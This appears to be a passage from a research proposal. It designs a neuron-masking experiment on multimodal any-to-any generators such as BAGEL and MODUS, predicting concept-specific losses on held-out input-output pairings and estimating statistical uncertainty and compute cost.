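1. For each concept, score the neurons on the five text pairings. Give each pairing equal weight and select one combined mask.
2. Apply this mask to new items from the same five pairings and measure the loss.
3. Use those losses to predict the loss in each held-out pairing, and record the predictions before testing them.
4. Test the held-out pairings with the combined mask, masks for one related and one unrelated concept, and five random masks. The random masks should have the same number of neurons in each layer and in each set of weights.
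5. Select another mask directly from the held-out pairing and test it on new items, to show how much damage the method can do when it has data from that pairing.

A simple prediction for input x and output y is:

L(x → y) = L(x → text) + L(text → y) − L(text → text)

Suppose that the "dog" mask reduces performance by 30% from sound to text, 40% from text to image and 20% from text to text. The predicted loss from sound to image is then 30 + 40 − 20 = 50%. A measured loss near 50% would support extending findings from text-based tests to this pairing. A loss near zero would suggest that the model relies on other neurons when it converts sound to images.

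The formula assumes that input and output effects add up. It will fail if a mask already removes almost all performance, so masks with moderate effects are more informative. Researchers should also compare the prediction with a simpler rule, such as the average loss over the five text pairings. If both predict equally well, the results offer no evidence for separate input and output effects.

The comparison between prediction and result combines four measured losses, so it is less precise than any one of them. If each loss had an independent standard error of 3.2 points, the comparison would have a standard error of about 6.5 points for one concept. Averaging over 20 independent concepts would reduce it to about 1.4 points. Using the same scenes in several pairings makes the errors somewhat dependent, so researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole scenes.

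The experiment also needs a two-modality model with the same backbone as the any-to-any model. Without one, a failure could mean either that the method has trouble with many modalities or that it can't find neurons for generation at all.

| Two-modality model | Any-to-any model | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| mask works | mask works, and the held-out predictions hold | the method and the pattern of effects carry over |
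| mask works | mask works only when text is the input or output | findings from text pairings don't extend to the others |
| mask works | mask fails everywhere | adding modalities, or the training this required, changed the result |
| mask fails | mask fails | the method may not suit this kind of generator |

BAGEL, which handles only text and images, and its extension MODUS are the most convenient pair for a first version of the test. Depth maps could replace sound. Researchers would leave out depth-to-depth conversion because MODUS learned to convert between different modalities. They would also need to select and match neurons separately in each of MODUS's two experts.

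MODUS should generate each output directly from the chosen input. On their project page, Ye and colleagues also demonstrate chained generation, in which each new output becomes part of the next input. If MODUS first generated a caption and then used it to make a depth map, a pairing meant to exclude text would include it.

Prompts for a single object would make the fairest comparison. On GenEval, BAGEL scored 0.98 and MODUS scored 0.99 for single objects, but BAGEL scored 0.74 and MODUS scored 0.68 for counting objects. With counting prompts, a difference between masks might only reflect MODUS's weaker starting performance.

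MODUS also received additional training, so a third model would help separate the effect of that training from the effect of adding modalities. Ye and colleagues trained such a model, a version of BAGEL given extra image-and-text data without the new modalities. It is not one of their two released checkpoints, so researchers would probably have to train it again.

The amount of computation seems manageable. The full nine-pairing design has 27,000 test items, and each needs ten runs: one without a mask, one with the combined mask, one with the direct mask, two with masks for other concepts and five with random masks. That gives 270,000 outputs. In a version with photographs and depth maps, about 180,000 of these would be images or maps.

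Ye and colleagues report that MODUS generates a surface-normal map on a GH200 processor in 2.05 seconds with 10 steps and 9.07 seconds with 50. At those speeds, generating the images and maps on one processor would take about 100 hours with 10 steps or 450 hours with 50. Ten steps might be enough, because using 10 instead of 50 raised the average surface-normal error only from 20.02° to 20.30°. Recording activations and grading the results would take more time.

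A larger version could cover all 15 modalities. Text occurs in 29 of the 225 input-output pairings, leaving 196 for held-out tests. Researchers could test 28 of these by arranging the other 14 modalities in a circle and pairing each one with the next two. Every modality in the circle would then appear twice as input and twice as output. If each of 20 concepts had 250 items per text pairing and 150 per held-out pairing, the dataset would need 229,000 items, compared with 1,125,000 for 250 items per concept in all 225 pairings.

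Neither version would test sound. To do that, researchers could run Dynin-Omni on written captions, photographs and spoken captions in the nine-pairing design. The comparison model would have to start from the same checkpoint and follow the same training procedure, but without speech. Researchers would probably have to train this model themselves, so the BAGEL and MODUS experiment would be easier to do first.
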